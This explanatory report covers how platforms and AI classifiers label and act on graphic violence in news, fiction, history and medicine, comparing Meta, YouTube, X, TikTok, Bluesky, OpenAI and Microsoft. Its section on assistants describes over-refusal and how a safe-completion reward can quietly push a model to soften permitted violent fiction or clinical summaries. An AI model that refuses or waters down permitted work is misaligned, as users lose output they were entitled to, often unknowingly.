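# Graphic violence labels and depictions in news, fiction, history and medicine

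## Graphic violence labels and the actions that follow them

Graphic violence is the depiction of injury or death in close physical detail, in words, pictures or video. It appears in war reporting, novels, films, histories and medical textbooks, and in clips that people share for enjoyment. Companies that host other people's posts use "graphic violence" as a category in content moderation, which means deciding what users may post and see. Companies that build assistants, language models that answer or decline users' requests, use the category too. After a person or a program labels a piece of content as graphic violence, the company may take it down, cover it, hide it from children, decline to write it, or do nothing.

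A depiction shows violence, a threat announces it, and instructions help somebody commit it. One post can contain all three, and moderation systems often put them in closely related categories. "Graphic" describes only how detailed a depiction is. "Gratuitous" is a judgement that a depiction is more graphic than any informative, artistic or clinical purpose requires. People use the two words interchangeably, which causes a good deal of confusion about moderation.

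### Detail, purpose and attitude

Calling a passage graphic tends to merge three separate questions. How much physical detail does it show? What is it for? What attitude does it take to the suffering? An invented example keeps them apart. Here are two sentences about a leg:

> The blast had opened the left calf from the knee to the ankle, and the shinbone showed white through the torn muscle. Blood had filled the boot and was running over the top.

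Now suppose that five writers use these sentences without changing a word.

| Where the sentences appear | What surrounds them | Purpose | Attitude to the wounded man |
|---|---|---|---|
| War report | The town, the date, his name, who fired the shell | To inform | Concern, kept in check |
| Novel | A medic finds her brother in a ditch | To tell a story | Grief, through the medic |
| History book | A stretcher-bearer's letter, then the day's death toll | To explain a battle | Distance |
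| Surgical note | Pulse, blood pressure, the planned operation | To treat him | None expressed |
| Mocking post | His name, laughing emoji, "hop along now" | To amuse | Contempt |

The detail is the same in every row, and a reader can judge it from the two sentences alone. To judge purpose and attitude, the reader also needs to know who shows the wound, to whom, in what genre or setting, and with what comment.

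Purpose and attitude also vary independently. A partisan news outlet can report a real shelling accurately and gloat over the casualties in the same paragraph. An uploader who posts a crash video for the blood may feel no malice towards the driver, in which case the clip is gratuitous but not cruel. In fiction, the attitude on the page may belong to a character. If the novel's narrator is a torturer who laughs at the leg, the contempt is his, and the reader can infer little from it about what the novelist thinks of suffering.

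Nor does the amount of detail track either of the other two. The mocker could delete both sentences, keep the name and "hop along now", and be just as cruel. The surgeon cannot delete them, since exposed bone and heavy bleeding are the findings that decide what happens in the operating theatre. (A real note would be terser, but it would carry the same facts.)

Platforms take context into account, at least in their written rules. Meta's *Violent and Graphic Content*, the rule for Facebook and Instagram, has separate provisions for visible innards, medical settings and remarks expressing pleasure in suffering. YouTube's guidance on exceptions contrasts surgery footage accompanied by an explanation of the operation with similar footage advertised in its title as a way to "gross out" the viewer.

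### From content to label to action

Between a post and its removal there are usually several steps, and different people control them.

The content first goes to a classifier, a model that assigns labels or scores. Human reviewers can also do this, often after another user complains. A label is a category, and a score is a number attached to that category. Somebody sets a threshold, the score at which the system acts, and a written policy or a few lines of code specifies the action.

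OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for its free classifier, includes an example in which the input is a single frame from a war film. On a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier scored the frame 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. It flagged the frame for violence but not for graphic violence. The output has no field showing that the frame comes from a film.

A score like 0.86 expresses the model's confidence that the category applies, not how severe the violence is. A sharp picture of a minor scuffle could in principle outscore a blurred picture of a massacre, so a confidence threshold is no substitute for a severity threshold. Other systems grade severity instead. Microsoft sorts content into four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high), and its customers choose the level at which flagging begins. With the threshold at medium, the filter flags medium and high content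 and lets low content pass.

Operators have the most freedom in deciding what happens after content is flagged. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. It suggests using them for logging, for audit trails or for sending items to human reviewers. It also warns that an assistant's refusal can itself trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. Developers can still make refusals automatic. NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, a guide to attaching this classifier to a chatbot, includes sample code that makes the bot refuse to respond and stop if the classifier flags the content. The sample then adds a separate check for violence scores above 0.5. Under code like that, anything that scored as the war-film frame did would be refused, though another operator's code could simply log the same score.

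OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the model behind the classifier, and notes that policies built on its scores may need recalibration. After an upgrade, the sentences about the leg could therefore cross a platform's threshold even though neither the writer nor the platform had changed anything.

### What a platform can do

The European Commission's *API and Schema* sets out the technical format in which platforms report their restrictions to a public database under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online services. For visibility restrictions, a platform can report that it removed a post, disabled access to it, demoted it, restricted it by age, restricted interaction with it, or labelled it. ("Labelled" refers to an action here, although a label is a category in the rest of this report.) Separate fields cover payments and accounts, so a video may stay online but stop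 earning money for its maker.

For the leg wound the choices that matter most are these:

- **Remove it.** Nobody on the platform can see the post.
- **Cover it with a warning screen.** A blur or cover with a notice hides the content until the viewer clicks through.
- **Limit it by age.** Only users whom the platform has recorded as adults can see it.
- **Stop recommending it.** People who look for the post still find it, but the platform no longer puts it in front of people who did not.
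- **Leave it alone.**

Platforms combine these actions. Meta, for instance, puts a warning screen on some imagery and also limits it to adults. Context can also change which action a platform takes. Under its *Violent or graphic content policies*, YouTube might remove footage of road-accident injuries, but may only age-restrict it when news coverage explains it.

The actions differ in whom they protect as well as in how strong they are. A warning screen helps viewers who would rather not see the wound. It does little for the man in the mocking post, since the people who click through are the ones who came to laugh. An age limit protects children but doesn't help him either. Ending recommendations makes the mocker's audience smaller but doesn't eliminate it. Removal is the only action that stops the mockery from circulating on the platform, but it is also the only one that would make the evidence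 in the war report unavailable to everyone.

### What an assistant can do

An AI assistant may have to decide how to handle graphic violence before the text exists, because users can ask it to write the text. For example, a novelist might request a violent scene set in a ditch, or a trainee surgeon might paste in a clinical note and ask for a summary. The assistant can answer in full, answer with less detail, or refuse.

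Developers long trained their models to choose between complying and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a middle option that OpenAI adopted for GPT-5. The model learns to choose among a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that stays general and omits restricted details, and a refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives.

Their training signal encourages the middle course. For safety-related prompts, one grader scores a response's helpfulness, *h*, and another scores its compliance with the safety policy, *s*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is *r = h × s*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full ditch scene earns *h* = 0.9, but the safety grader wrongly treats the exposed bone as a borderline violation and gives *s* = 0.5. The reward is 0.45. A softened scene with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 earns 0.6, so training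 favours it. Such an error produces a blander paragraph instead of a refusal, and the novelist may never learn that anything went wrong.

Yuan and colleagues developed the approach chiefly with dangerous knowledge in mind. Their running example is a request for the electrical values needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. Those values make an answer usable for harm, so withholding them reduces the danger. Details in a depiction, such as the colour of a shinbone, don't help anyone cause harm, so cutting them makes the passage milder without reducing danger in the same sense. Sometimes the user wants a milder passage, but in the summary of the surgical note it is a mistake, because "a serious leg injury" leaves out the findings that the next doctor needs.

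An over-refusal is the error of refusing a request that the assistant's own rules permit. Refusing to help the novelist would be an over-refusal under any rules that allow violent fiction.

### False positives and false negatives

Microsoft's guide for customers defines a false positive as a system flagging harmless content as harmful, and a false negative as a system failing to flag harmful content. If a platform wanted to remove only mockery of victims, taking down the surgical note would be a false positive and leaving the mocking post up would be a false negative.

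Microsoft advises customers who find such errors to check the context of the content and to try a different severity threshold. For the leg wound, only the advice about context can help. Suppose the classifier receives only the two sentences and gives them a score of 0.7. The score is the same in all five settings because the input is the same. With the threshold at 0.5, the platform removes the mocking post along with the report, the novel, the history and the surgeon's note, which makes one correct removal and four false positives. With the threshold at 0.8, it removes nothing and has one false negative. No threshold removes only the mocking post. A better classifier of the same kind would not help either, because its input would still be identical in all five settings. The platform has to supply more context, such as the caption, the account or the rest of the chapter, or ask a person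 who can see it.

Whether a label counts as an error also depends on what the label means. If "graphic" means close physical detail, the classifier that labels all five texts graphic has made no mistake. The platform makes the four errors afterwards, when it treats the label as a judgement about a text's purpose and removes everything that carries it. If "graphic" is supposed to mean "gratuitous", the classifier itself made the four errors. The posts, scores and removals are the same in both cases, but the classifier's error rate is zero under the first definition and four in five under the second. A reported accuracy figure for a violence classifier therefore means little until one knows what its labels were meant to identify.

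Both kinds of error do harm. Meta's *Violent and Graphic Content in Human Rights Abuse Contexts* (2023), a presentation to the company's policy forum, says restrictions are meant to safeguard the dignity of the people in the footage, keep bad actors from making violence seem normal, and limit the risk of psychological trauma to viewers. In the leg wound example, the people at risk are the stranger who comes across the image over breakfast, the man's family, and the audience that might learn from the mocking post to treat his pain as a joke. The presentation also acknowledges that people may share some graphic videos to raise awareness of human rights abuses or other atrocities, and gives the example of a video of a wounded civilian in Sudan.

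Graphic depictions can serve as evidence as well as raise awareness. A war report may be the best public record of who fired a shell. History and fiction also have reason to include graphic detail, since a reader who learns only that there were "casualties" has missed much of what the battle was like. In medicine, surgeons learn to treat wounds by looking at them.

The same person can have an interest in showing an image and in restricting it. The wounded man may want a court to see exactly what the shell did to his leg, but not want anyone at his old school to see it with laughing emojis underneath.

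## How platform rules treat real, medical and fictional violence

Meta, YouTube, X, TikTok and Bluesky all publish their rules on graphic violence, but they treat context quite differently. Meta mostly lists things that a reviewer can see, YouTube gives a lot of weight to why somebody uploaded the footage, and Bluesky leaves much of the decision to the viewer. A severed hand is a good test case because Meta, YouTube, X and TikTok all name severed limbs or dismemberment among the injuries they restrict most tightly.

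### One severed hand under Meta's rule

Suppose that a shell takes off a man's hand in a street, and that five posts on Facebook show a severed hand. Under Meta's standard on violent and graphic content they fare as follows:

- A passer-by's video of the man in the street comes down.
- A still photograph of the same man stays up behind a warning screen, and only adults can open it.
- A video of surgeons reattaching the hand also stays up behind a warning screen, for adults only.
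- A clip from a horror film in which a character loses a hand gets an age limit and no warning screen.
- The still photograph again, now with the caption "Made my day, somebody give him a hand", comes down.

These results depend on four facts: whether the post is a video or a still, whether the setting is medical, whether the person is fictional, and whether a comment takes pleasure in the suffering. Meta treats imagery of burned or charred people, throat-slitting, and visible innards the same way as dismemberment. It counts bone and muscle as innards, so it would also remove a video of the leg wound with the bare shinbone.

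Meta's rule covers imagery and applies to text only when the text comments on a picture. So it doesn't apply to a novelist's paragraph about the hand or a historian's quotation from a stretcher-bearer's letter. It also doesn't apply to a mocking joke posted without the photograph, though another of Meta's rules might.

Rules based on a list of visible things rank injuries differently from the way most people would. Meta puts violent deaths in the tier for warning screens, whether the post is a video or a still. It can therefore leave up a video of a man shot dead at a distance, with no torn tissue in view, but remove a video of a man who lost his hand and lived. If someone posts a single frame of the removed video as a photograph, it stays up behind a warning screen. Meta gives no reason for treating video and stills differently. Moving footage with sound is presumably harder to watch, and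 a single frame may show the injury without the events that would show who caused it.

Meta removes sadistic remarks about imagery that would otherwise get a warning screen, but it exempts medical settings and acts of self-defence. The provision therefore doesn't cover a cruel joke under the surgery video, or a horror fan's delight at the film clip, which carries only an age limit. Leaving out the horror fan seems right, since nobody was hurt. But imagery whose only graphic feature is blood also gets just an age limit, so the provision doesn't cover somebody who gloats over a real man's bleeding nose. It also applies to people who make sadistic remarks while offering or asking for the restricted kinds of footage.

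Reviewers have to know whether violent content is fictional, because the rules often treat it differently from real violence. Meta age-restricts fictional images of severed limbs whether they are drawn or photorealistic. For some less severe content, such as a knife piercing skin, it restricts fiction only when the image is photorealistic. A convincing film clip without its credits is hard for any reviewer to judge, because the same footage of a severed hand should be removed if the hand is real and age-restricted if it is a prop.

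Some of Meta's rules depend on facts outside the post. The company removes imagery or audio of a violent death if a family member asks and a police record, death certificate, media report or similar evidence confirms the death. It also removes video of people burning themselves in protest. It may allow imagery of a violent death when the depiction is incidental.

### Raising awareness and the newsworthiness allowance

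In the rationale that opens its standard, Meta recognises that people share such imagery to condemn human rights abuses or armed conflict, and promises room for "awareness raising". The provisions below it contain no general exception for this purpose. Under the text of the rule, Meta would have to remove the video of the man in the street even if a human rights group uploaded it with a careful explanation, just as it would if the passer-by did. Meta's policy forum discussed footage of this kind in 2023, but the current standard still has no such exception.

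*Providing context on sensitive or misleading content* lists what Meta covers with warning screens on Facebook, including descriptions of bullying or harassment "if shared to raise awareness". Meta can therefore write a rule that depends on why content is shared, but its graphic violence policy mentions purpose only as an aspiration in the preamble.

The human rights group can hope for a newsworthiness allowance. Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content* dates the allowance to October 2016, after worldwide criticism of the company for removing "Napalm Girl", the photograph of a burned child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. The allowance lets content that may break a rule stay up if its public interest outweighs the risk of harm. Reviewers consider several factors before they escalate a candidate to Meta's Content Policy team.

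Meta sees more reason to keep a post if it reveals an imminent threat to public health or safety, or gives voice to a view in a current political debate. It also considers conditions in the country, including whether there is a war or an election and whether the press is free. Reasons to remove a post include physical, emotional and financial harm and any direct threat to public safety. Meta says it draws on international human rights standards, but it doesn't publish how much weight it gives each factor. It also says it does not presume that anyone's speech is newsworthy, including politicians' speech.

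One of its examples is similar to the severed hand. The Ukrainian Defense Ministry shared a video that very briefly shows an unidentified charred body. Meta normally removes video of charred people but kept this one because it documented an ongoing armed conflict. The company added a warning screen and limited the video to adults, as it would have done by default for a still photograph of the body.

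The passer-by's footage documents an armed conflict just as well, but it might still do worse if the man's face is visible or the camera stays on the wound. A reviewer would also first have to notice that it deserved escalation, and few posts get that far. Meta documented 44 newsworthiness decisions in the year to June 2025, 32 the year before, and nearly 70 in each of the two years before that. Of the 44, 20 concerned politicians. These totals cover every rule, not only graphic violence; one allowance was for a Brazilian politician's post with a film clip that showed nipples. The number of posts allowed may be higher than the totals suggest, because six of the 44 allowances were "scaled", which means they can cover many posts, such as every use of a phrase. Even so, a few dozen decisions a year cannot be the main way a service of Meta's size distinguishes a war report from a clip shared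 for fun.

### YouTube's test of purpose

YouTube prohibits footage of accidents, torture, the aftermath of attacks and similar scenes only when somebody posts it "with the intent to shock or disgust viewers". Its ban on video of dead bodies with very severe injuries, such as a lost limb, does not have that condition, so such a video may break the rule whatever the uploader meant.

A video that breaks YouTube's rules on graphic violence can still qualify for an exception for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic content. YouTube says reviewers first check whether a video violates a rule and, if it does, whether it contains enough context to excuse it. For graphic violence, enough context usually means basic facts, such as who is in the footage, where and when it happened, and why the uploader is showing it. Security footage of a violent robbery is more likely to qualify with those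 details than with a laughing emoji over the victims.

Reviewers can't read an uploader's mind, so YouTube gives them signs to look for. Titles like "Crazy accident" and "Warning: Lots of blood" count against a video of people hurt on the road. It matters how long the injury is on screen, whether the uploader has blurred it, and whether the gore is the focus. The passer-by's video with a reporter's voice naming the street and the date would probably stay up with an age restriction. The same footage under the title "Warning: Lots of blood" would probably come down. (That title would be a considerate thing to write if the only concern were to spare sensitive viewers. YouTube takes it as an advertisement.)

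YouTube allows footage of surgery unless it is presented to disgust viewers. It usually allows scenes from horror films too, as long as the video or its description makes clear that they are fiction. It may restrict such scenes by age, and is more likely to do so when they show real actors than when they are animated. YouTube also judges a video less favorably if the uploader has kept only the most violent part of the film. It bans a staged scene on the same terms as real footage if viewers can't tell it is staged, so the uploader has to make that clear.

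YouTube's guidance on exceptions requires videos showing graphic violence to give context in the picture or sound, because the title may not appear when someone embeds the video on another site. Context in pinned comments or channel descriptions may not count. YouTube's rule on violent content is a little looser for footage of war zones and humanitarian crises, where it also accepts context in the title or description. An uploader who reads only one of the two documents could easily misunderstand what is required.

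YouTube may make no exception, however good the explanation, for footage of the act of decapitation, violent sexual assault, unmodified re-uploads of terrorist groups' material, or footage that a perpetrator filmed during a deadly attack. The last category depends on who was filming. If a gunman had filmed the man losing his hand, a historian's narration might not be enough to keep the footage up, but a bystander's footage of the same moment could qualify for an exception.

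In *A look at how we treat educational, documentary, scientific, and artistic content*, YouTube addressed whether officials, media outlets and celebrities get exceptions, and said that it enforces its policies regardless of the speaker. Material in the public interest can qualify for an exception, as can educational, documentary, scientific and artistic content. According to Naidu (2025), *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions*, YouTube spelled this out in December 2025 for several of its other rules, including those on hate speech and misinformation.

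### X and TikTok

X's *Violent Content* (2025) bans "gratuitous gore", which it defines entirely by what is visible: dismembered or mutilated people, charred remains, exposed organs or bones, and the torture or killing of animals. A photograph of the severed hand fits that definition whether it comes from a forensic report or a joke account. A separate provision further down considers purpose, allowing excessively gory media to stay up behind a content warning if it is associated with newsworthy events, raises awareness or calls for political action. X therefore includes in its rule the exception that Meta includes only in its rationale, and a reviewer can apply it without sending the post to a special team.

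X also allows media from history books, museum stills, painted or illustrated art, and simulated blood for entertainment without any restriction, but it doesn't define when a picture becomes historical. Read literally, its rules require no warning for a photograph of a severed hand from a history of the First World War, but they require both a warning and a reason for a similar photograph taken last week.

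X makes limited allowance for medical images. It does not restrict scars, stitches or prosthetics, and it allows graphic medical procedures behind a warning if they are not "excessively gory". Surgery to reattach a hand exposes bone, which X lists as gore. The exception for gore mentions news, awareness and politics but not surgery, so a reviewer could reasonably decide the case either way.

The mocking caption is also hard to classify. X bans celebrating violent acts that harmed somebody but allows humour and memes in violent media. "Somebody give him a hand" could be allowed as a meme about an injury or banned as praise for the shelling.

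X relies on users to mark their own graphic posts, and changes the account settings of people who repeatedly fail to. Users who are under 18 or haven't given a birth date cannot open marked posts. X may also remove images of an identifiable person's death at the family's request, unless it finds that the public interest outweighs the request.

TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with the state's attorney general, reproduces the guidelines that took effect on 13 September 2025. According to *Community Guidelines* (2026), a page that tracks changes to the guidelines, TikTok announced that it would replace them on 24 September 2026. The 2025 version is still useful for comparison because it relies heavily on keeping posts out of recommendations (the "For You" feed on TikTok), which the other platforms' graphic-violence rules hardly mention.

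Under that version, TikTok bans real dismembered, mutilated or burned bodies. In public-interest contexts such as war or natural disaster, it shows graphic injury only to adults and keeps it out of the feed. Even in those contexts, it generally bans the moment of a violent death or mutilation. TikTok might therefore allow a video of the man after the shelling, but it would not allow one of the shell hitting him. It leaves the horror film up but keeps it out of the feed. It does not restrict blood in an educational, scientific, fictional or artistic context.

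TikTok's general list of public-interest exceptions covers documentary, educational, medical, satirical and artistic posts, as well as "counterspeech" (posts that answer harmful speech). TikTok considers whether a post raises awareness or challenges harmful behaviour, and it suggests that users make this clear with captions, stickers or a voiceover. Its harassment rules ban degrading people who have been through a tragedy, whether or not the post has a warning screen or includes a picture. A joke mocking such people, posted without an image, would therefore break TikTok's harassment rules but not Meta's graphic-violence standard.

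### Bluesky's settings for labelled posts

Bluesky, a smaller network with about 40 million users, lets each user choose how the app treats posts that the company or its software has labelled. Bluesky's *Composable Moderation* set out this plan early on, with an automated first pass that removes illegal content and labels objectionable material before users choose to hide, warn or show. "Hide" removes labelled posts from the user's feeds, "warn" covers them with a notice, and "show", which the software calls "ignore", leaves them uncovered with only a small badge.

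According to the documentation for the AT Protocol, the open technical standard on which Bluesky runs, the label for graphic media puts a warning on images, and only adults who have turned on adult content can click through. The documentation also allows people to apply the label to their own posts. Anyone may set up an additional labelling service, and Bluesky lets the operator define new labels and decide whether each one blurs the whole post, only the media or nothing.

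With this design, nobody has to decide for everyone whether the severed hand is worth seeing. A war reporter can leave such posts uncovered, and somebody who has just lost a relative can hide them all. But users can only choose by label. If operations and war casualties both carry the graphic-media label, a trainee surgeon who wants to see only the operations has one setting for both, unless another labelling service separates them and the trainee finds it and subscribes. The EFF, a digital rights organisation, contrasts this build-your-own filter with platforms that decide centrally, and also calls it overwhelming.

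The setting also has no effect on posts without a label. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) audited Bluesky's own labels from 2025. Sexual and graphic labels appeared within seconds, which indicates that software applied them, while the median "rude" label took 8.4 days. The researchers agreed with 83.7 per cent of the labels in a sample of 1,000 labelled posts. Among 1,000 random posts, however, Bluesky had labelled only 22.2 per cent of those the researchers judged harmful. These figures cover all kinds of harm and rest on the researchers' own judgements, so the rate for graphic violence could be quite different. If it is similarly low, a user who picks "hide" will still see much of what the setting is meant to hide.

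Bluesky takes some posts down for everyone. Singh and colleagues also describe separate labelling services that Bluesky runs for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil to comply with national law. Users in those countries cannot adjust them. The services have been little used so far. The German one hid 66 posts and the Turkish one hid six, while the Indian and Russian ones had issued no labels.

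### What each rule recognises

The table follows the wording of the rules, and reviewers may apply them differently. "Adults only" means an age limit, and "screen" means a warning screen.

| Platform | News and war | Medicine | Fiction | Mocking comment on a real injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Severed-limb video removed and stills kept behind a screen, adults only; a newsworthiness allowance can save the video | Screen, adults only | Adults only | Removed if the imagery would need a screen; surgery and self-defence exempt |
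| YouTube | Allowed or adults only, if the uploader explains the footage | Allowed or adults only, unless meant to shock | Usually kept, sometimes adults only, if clearly fiction | Counts as a sign of intent to shock, which can lead to removal |
| X | Gore kept behind a screen if newsworthy or meant to raise awareness | Screen below the gore threshold; no medical exception above it | Simulated blood and painted art unrestricted | Celebrating violence banned, humour allowed |
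| TikTok (2025 rules) | Adults only and not recommended; the most graphic footage removed | Case-by-case exception | Not recommended | Banned as degrading a victim of tragedy |
| Bluesky | User's setting for the label | Same setting | Same setting | Same setting for the image |

### Visible criteria and tests of purpose

The practical argument for Meta's approach is that reviewers can apply it consistently. The company has more than 15,000 reviewers and applies the same policies worldwide. Two reviewers who have never heard of the war and don't speak the man's language can still agree that the post is a video and that a hand is missing. Uploaders can also predict the result. This advantage is plausible but unmeasured, because none of the five companies' rules includes a figure for how often reviewers agree. Meta's own remarks support it indirectly. The company concedes that decisions under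 its newsworthiness allowance, which require it to judge purpose, "can be highly subjective" and that people often disagree about the standards.

A drawback of the rule is that it treats uploaders the same whatever their purpose. An uploader loses the video of the man in the street whether he wants to identify the unit that shelled the man or collects images of severed hands. The only sign of purpose that counts under Meta's standard is a sadistic caption, which can only make the outcome stricter. A collector who posts a photograph without a caption gets the same warning screen as an investigator.

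YouTube's approach can separate these two people if their uploads include the right context. A narrator who gives the date and the street satisfies much of the test, and the collector can learn to do that. YouTube has partly anticipated this by not guaranteeing an exception to people who add context and by noting that "Don't try this at home" may not be enough. The opposite error, denying an exception to genuine documentation, seems harder to prevent. Somebody who films a shelling on a phone and uploads it while running for a cellar will probably not add a voiceover, whereas a broadcaster will. Although the test ignores who the speaker is, as YouTube intends, it favours speakers who have time and editing software.

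Scale makes all of this harder. According to allAfrica's *Kenya*, a news item on TikTok's enforcement figures, users published more than 42.2 billion videos between April and June 2026, or over 5,000 a second. TikTok removed about 188.3 million videos under all its rules combined, and automated systems detected 97.4 per cent of those. It restored around 6.3 million after appeals, roughly 3 per cent of the removals. That is a lower bound on mistaken removals, because many people never appeal and some valid appeals fail.

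At that volume, software makes most of the first judgements about purpose. TikTok's systems check a video's images, keywords, title, description and sound before it goes up. They remove it automatically when confidence in a violation is high and pass doubtful cases to moderators. In 2024 moderators removed 60 per cent fewer videos as shocking or graphic, as the software took over more of the work. This spared them a lot of distressing footage, but it also meant that fewer removals were made by someone who might have recognised a documentary. TikTok has begun to use large language models for moderation and expects that they can be more precise and consistent than people. That would weaken the claim that purpose is too hard to judge at scale, but the filing gives no accuracy figures for graphic violence.

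TikTok's moderation process misread a clear purpose in at least one recent case. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026) describes a video in which one of the British charity's fact-checkers advised viewers on how to avoid false claims about conflict in the Middle East. She explained her purpose aloud, as TikTok advises people to do, but TikTok removed the video for "violent and criminal behaviour" and rejected the charity's appeal. The notice cited the rule on threats and the glorification of violence, so the case is only weak evidence of how TikTok handles pictures of injuries, and one video can't show how often such mistakes happen.

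A platform can make such errors less harmful, without getting better at judging purpose, by choosing a milder action for doubtful cases. Meta does this with photographs. It covers a still of the severed hand, limits it to adults and removes it only if the poster gloats in the caption, without trying to find out why somebody posted it. If it treated video the same way, the passer-by's footage would stay available without anyone having to declare it newsworthy. More viewers would also come across moving images of mutilation, and how much that matters depends partly on whether warning screens work.

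## What classifier labels and assistant rules say about context

The definitions behind moderation software can be far shorter than the rules for human reviewers. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 26,298 words in Meta's moderation policies, 10,643 in TikTok's, 9,412 in X's and 3,014 in Bluesky's. OpenAI defines its label for graphic violence in eleven words, though the platform totals cover every kind of harm.

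The shortness of the definitions only partly explains why OpenAI's violence labels leave out context. OpenAI includes purpose in its 23-word definition of sexual content, and it includes context in the rules for its assistants.

### OpenAI's violence labels

OpenAI's free moderation classifier has two labels for violence. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), "violence" means content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, and "violence/graphic" means content that does so "in graphic detail". Both labels apply to text and images. Neither definition mentions news, medicine, history, fiction or whether the author approves of what happened.

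All five versions of the leg wound (the war report, the novel, the history book, the surgical note and the mocking post) fit both definitions. The mocking post's cruelty falls under a different label, "harassment", which covers harassing language towards any target. A developer who wanted to catch the mocking post but not the surgical note could limit action to posts flagged for both graphic violence and harassment. That might work for a cruel caption, but it would fail when the joke is part of the picture, because the classifier scores harassment only in text.

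OpenAI can include purpose in a label's definition, as it does with "sexual". In *Moderations*, the technical reference for the classifier, that label covers content "meant to arouse sexual excitement" and excludes sex education and wellness. A sex-education leaflet is therefore exempt, but a first-aid manual with a photograph of a severed finger has no similar exemption.

### What the change to "depicts" removed

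The violence label once had an exemption too. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built the classifier. The paper defines violence as content that "depicts or shows support for physical violence" and divides it into three categories. Extremely graphic violence counted as undesired, as did threats and support for violence, but "neutral depictions of contextualized violence" did not.

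The exemption leaves some hard cases open. A history of a battle seems to qualify, but a novel in which a medic finds her brother in a ditch is hardly neutral. The surgical note is neutral and medical, but an annotator might still call its exposed bone extremely graphic, and the taxonomy doesn't settle which description takes precedence. Markov and colleagues conceded that some sentences their taxonomy treats as undesired, such as "I will kill you", may be acceptable in fiction.

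*ProGuard* (2025), a paper on a safety classifier for text and images, uses narrower definitions under category names that match OpenAI's. Its "violence" category covers content that "promotes or glorifies violence or celebrates the suffering or humiliation of others", and its graphic category requires "serious physical injury in extreme graphic detail". This was probably OpenAI's own early wording for developers. OpenAI was using its present wording by November 2024, since *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024), a comparison of language models as moderators, describes OpenAI's violence category in nearly the same words as the current documentation.

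The three definitions of the wider "violence" label treat the leg wound quite differently:

| Text about the leg | "Promotes or glorifies" | 2022 taxonomy | Current definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| War report | Not violence | Exempt if neutral | Violence |
| Novel | Not violence | Unclear | Violence |
| History book | Not violence | Exempt if neutral | Violence |
| Surgical note | Not violence | Exempt unless extremely graphic | Violence |
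| Mocking post | Violence | Violence | Violence |

The narrower wording classified text by its attitude to violence. The 2022 taxonomy included depictions of violence but exempted some because of their context. The current definition neither considers attitude nor makes exceptions for context. For the graphic label, it also drops the words "serious" and "extreme", so a detailed description of a split lip could now qualify.

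OpenAI gives no reason for the change in its documents. One plausible reason is that it makes labelling more consistent, since two annotators are more likely to agree that a text depicts an injury than that it celebrates one. Markov and colleagues found that imprecise instructions force annotators to rely on their own judgement, and that the model learns poorly from the resulting data. The change also affects what counts as a mistake. OpenAI's example film frame, which scores 0.86 for violence, is a correct detection under the current wording but would have been a false positive under "promotes or glorifies".

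The classifier may still be more lenient than its definition. OpenAI's 2026 guide for developers refers readers to the 2022 paper for details of how it annotates data, so its annotators may still exempt neutral depictions. A developer can't tell from the published definition whether they do.

### Microsoft's severity levels

Microsoft assigns text and images one of four severity levels, from safe to high, based partly on context. For text, it rates terms related to violence as safe in education, media, history, medicine and science, and fiction that shows violent or graphic scenes without glorifying them as low. The medium level for text includes "historical references to genocide and the Holocaust without endorsement or glorification", and references to known mass shootings on the same condition.

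History in general is therefore rated safe, but the history of the Holocaust is rated more severe than a graphic scene in a novel. Some sentences also fit several levels. A survivor's sentence "I was fourteen when they took us to Treblinka" is history (safe), a personal experience of violence (low) and a reference to the Holocaust (medium).

Microsoft's levels for images follow a different pattern. Wounds and surgical treatment are safe, death in a historical or funerary setting is low, and an autopsy is medium. Dismemberment and "graphic injuries and death" are high. A photograph of the open leg could therefore be safe as a wound or high as a graphic injury. A press photograph of a massacre victim is likely to be high, because Microsoft puts corpses in war crimes at that level. Microsoft lists journalism as a safe context in its image levels for hate, but not in those for violence.

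The customer's threshold then decides what the filter flags:

| Content | Severity | Threshold at low | Threshold at medium | Threshold at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent terms in medicine or general history (text) | Safe | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Surgical treatment (image) | Safe | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Graphic fiction without glorification (text) | Low | Flagged | Passes | Passes |
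| Holocaust reference without endorsement (text) | Medium | Flagged | Flagged | Passes |
| Advice on shooting a stranger (text) | Medium | Flagged | Flagged | Passes |
| Autopsy (image) | Medium | Flagged | Flagged | Passes |
| Reference to forced labour (text) | High | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Dismemberment (image) | High | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |

Microsoft gives the advice on shooting a stranger as an example of medium severity. A sober reference to the Holocaust is at the same level, so no threshold can block the advice and allow the reference. A school that wants a history tutor has to choose between a filter that flags lessons on the Holocaust and one that allows tips on murder. On a literal reading of the levels, the second filter would still flag a lesson that mentions forced labour. Microsoft suggests that customers with educational, medical or creative content consider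 a custom policy, and the school would need one.

Microsoft's documentation also appears to have two labels reversed. It calls the low threshold the "least restrictive setting" and the high threshold the "most restrictive setting", but describes the low threshold as flagging the most content and the high threshold as flagging only the most severe. A cautious administrator who trusts the labels and picks "high" will get the weakest filter short of switching it off. Microsoft doesn't state the default threshold alongside these definitions, so customers have to check their own configuration to find out which column of the table applies to them.

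A second Microsoft guide, for the moderation service Azure AI Content Safety, uses the same categories but rates text on a scale from 0 to 7, with each pair of steps corresponding to one of the four levels. Fiction at step 2 must be "not extremely graphic", and "explicit physical damage in high gore" appears at step 6, which counts as high. A very bloody chapter of a novel could therefore be low under the first guide and high under this one.

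In the second guide, severity is meant to measure how serious the consequences of showing the content would be. That is a good reason to consider context, because a picture of an open wound has different consequences in a surgical course than in a children's game. But this definition doesn't obviously explain why a textbook sentence about genocide should rank above a torture scene in a thriller.

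### Hive's classes and Bluesky's label

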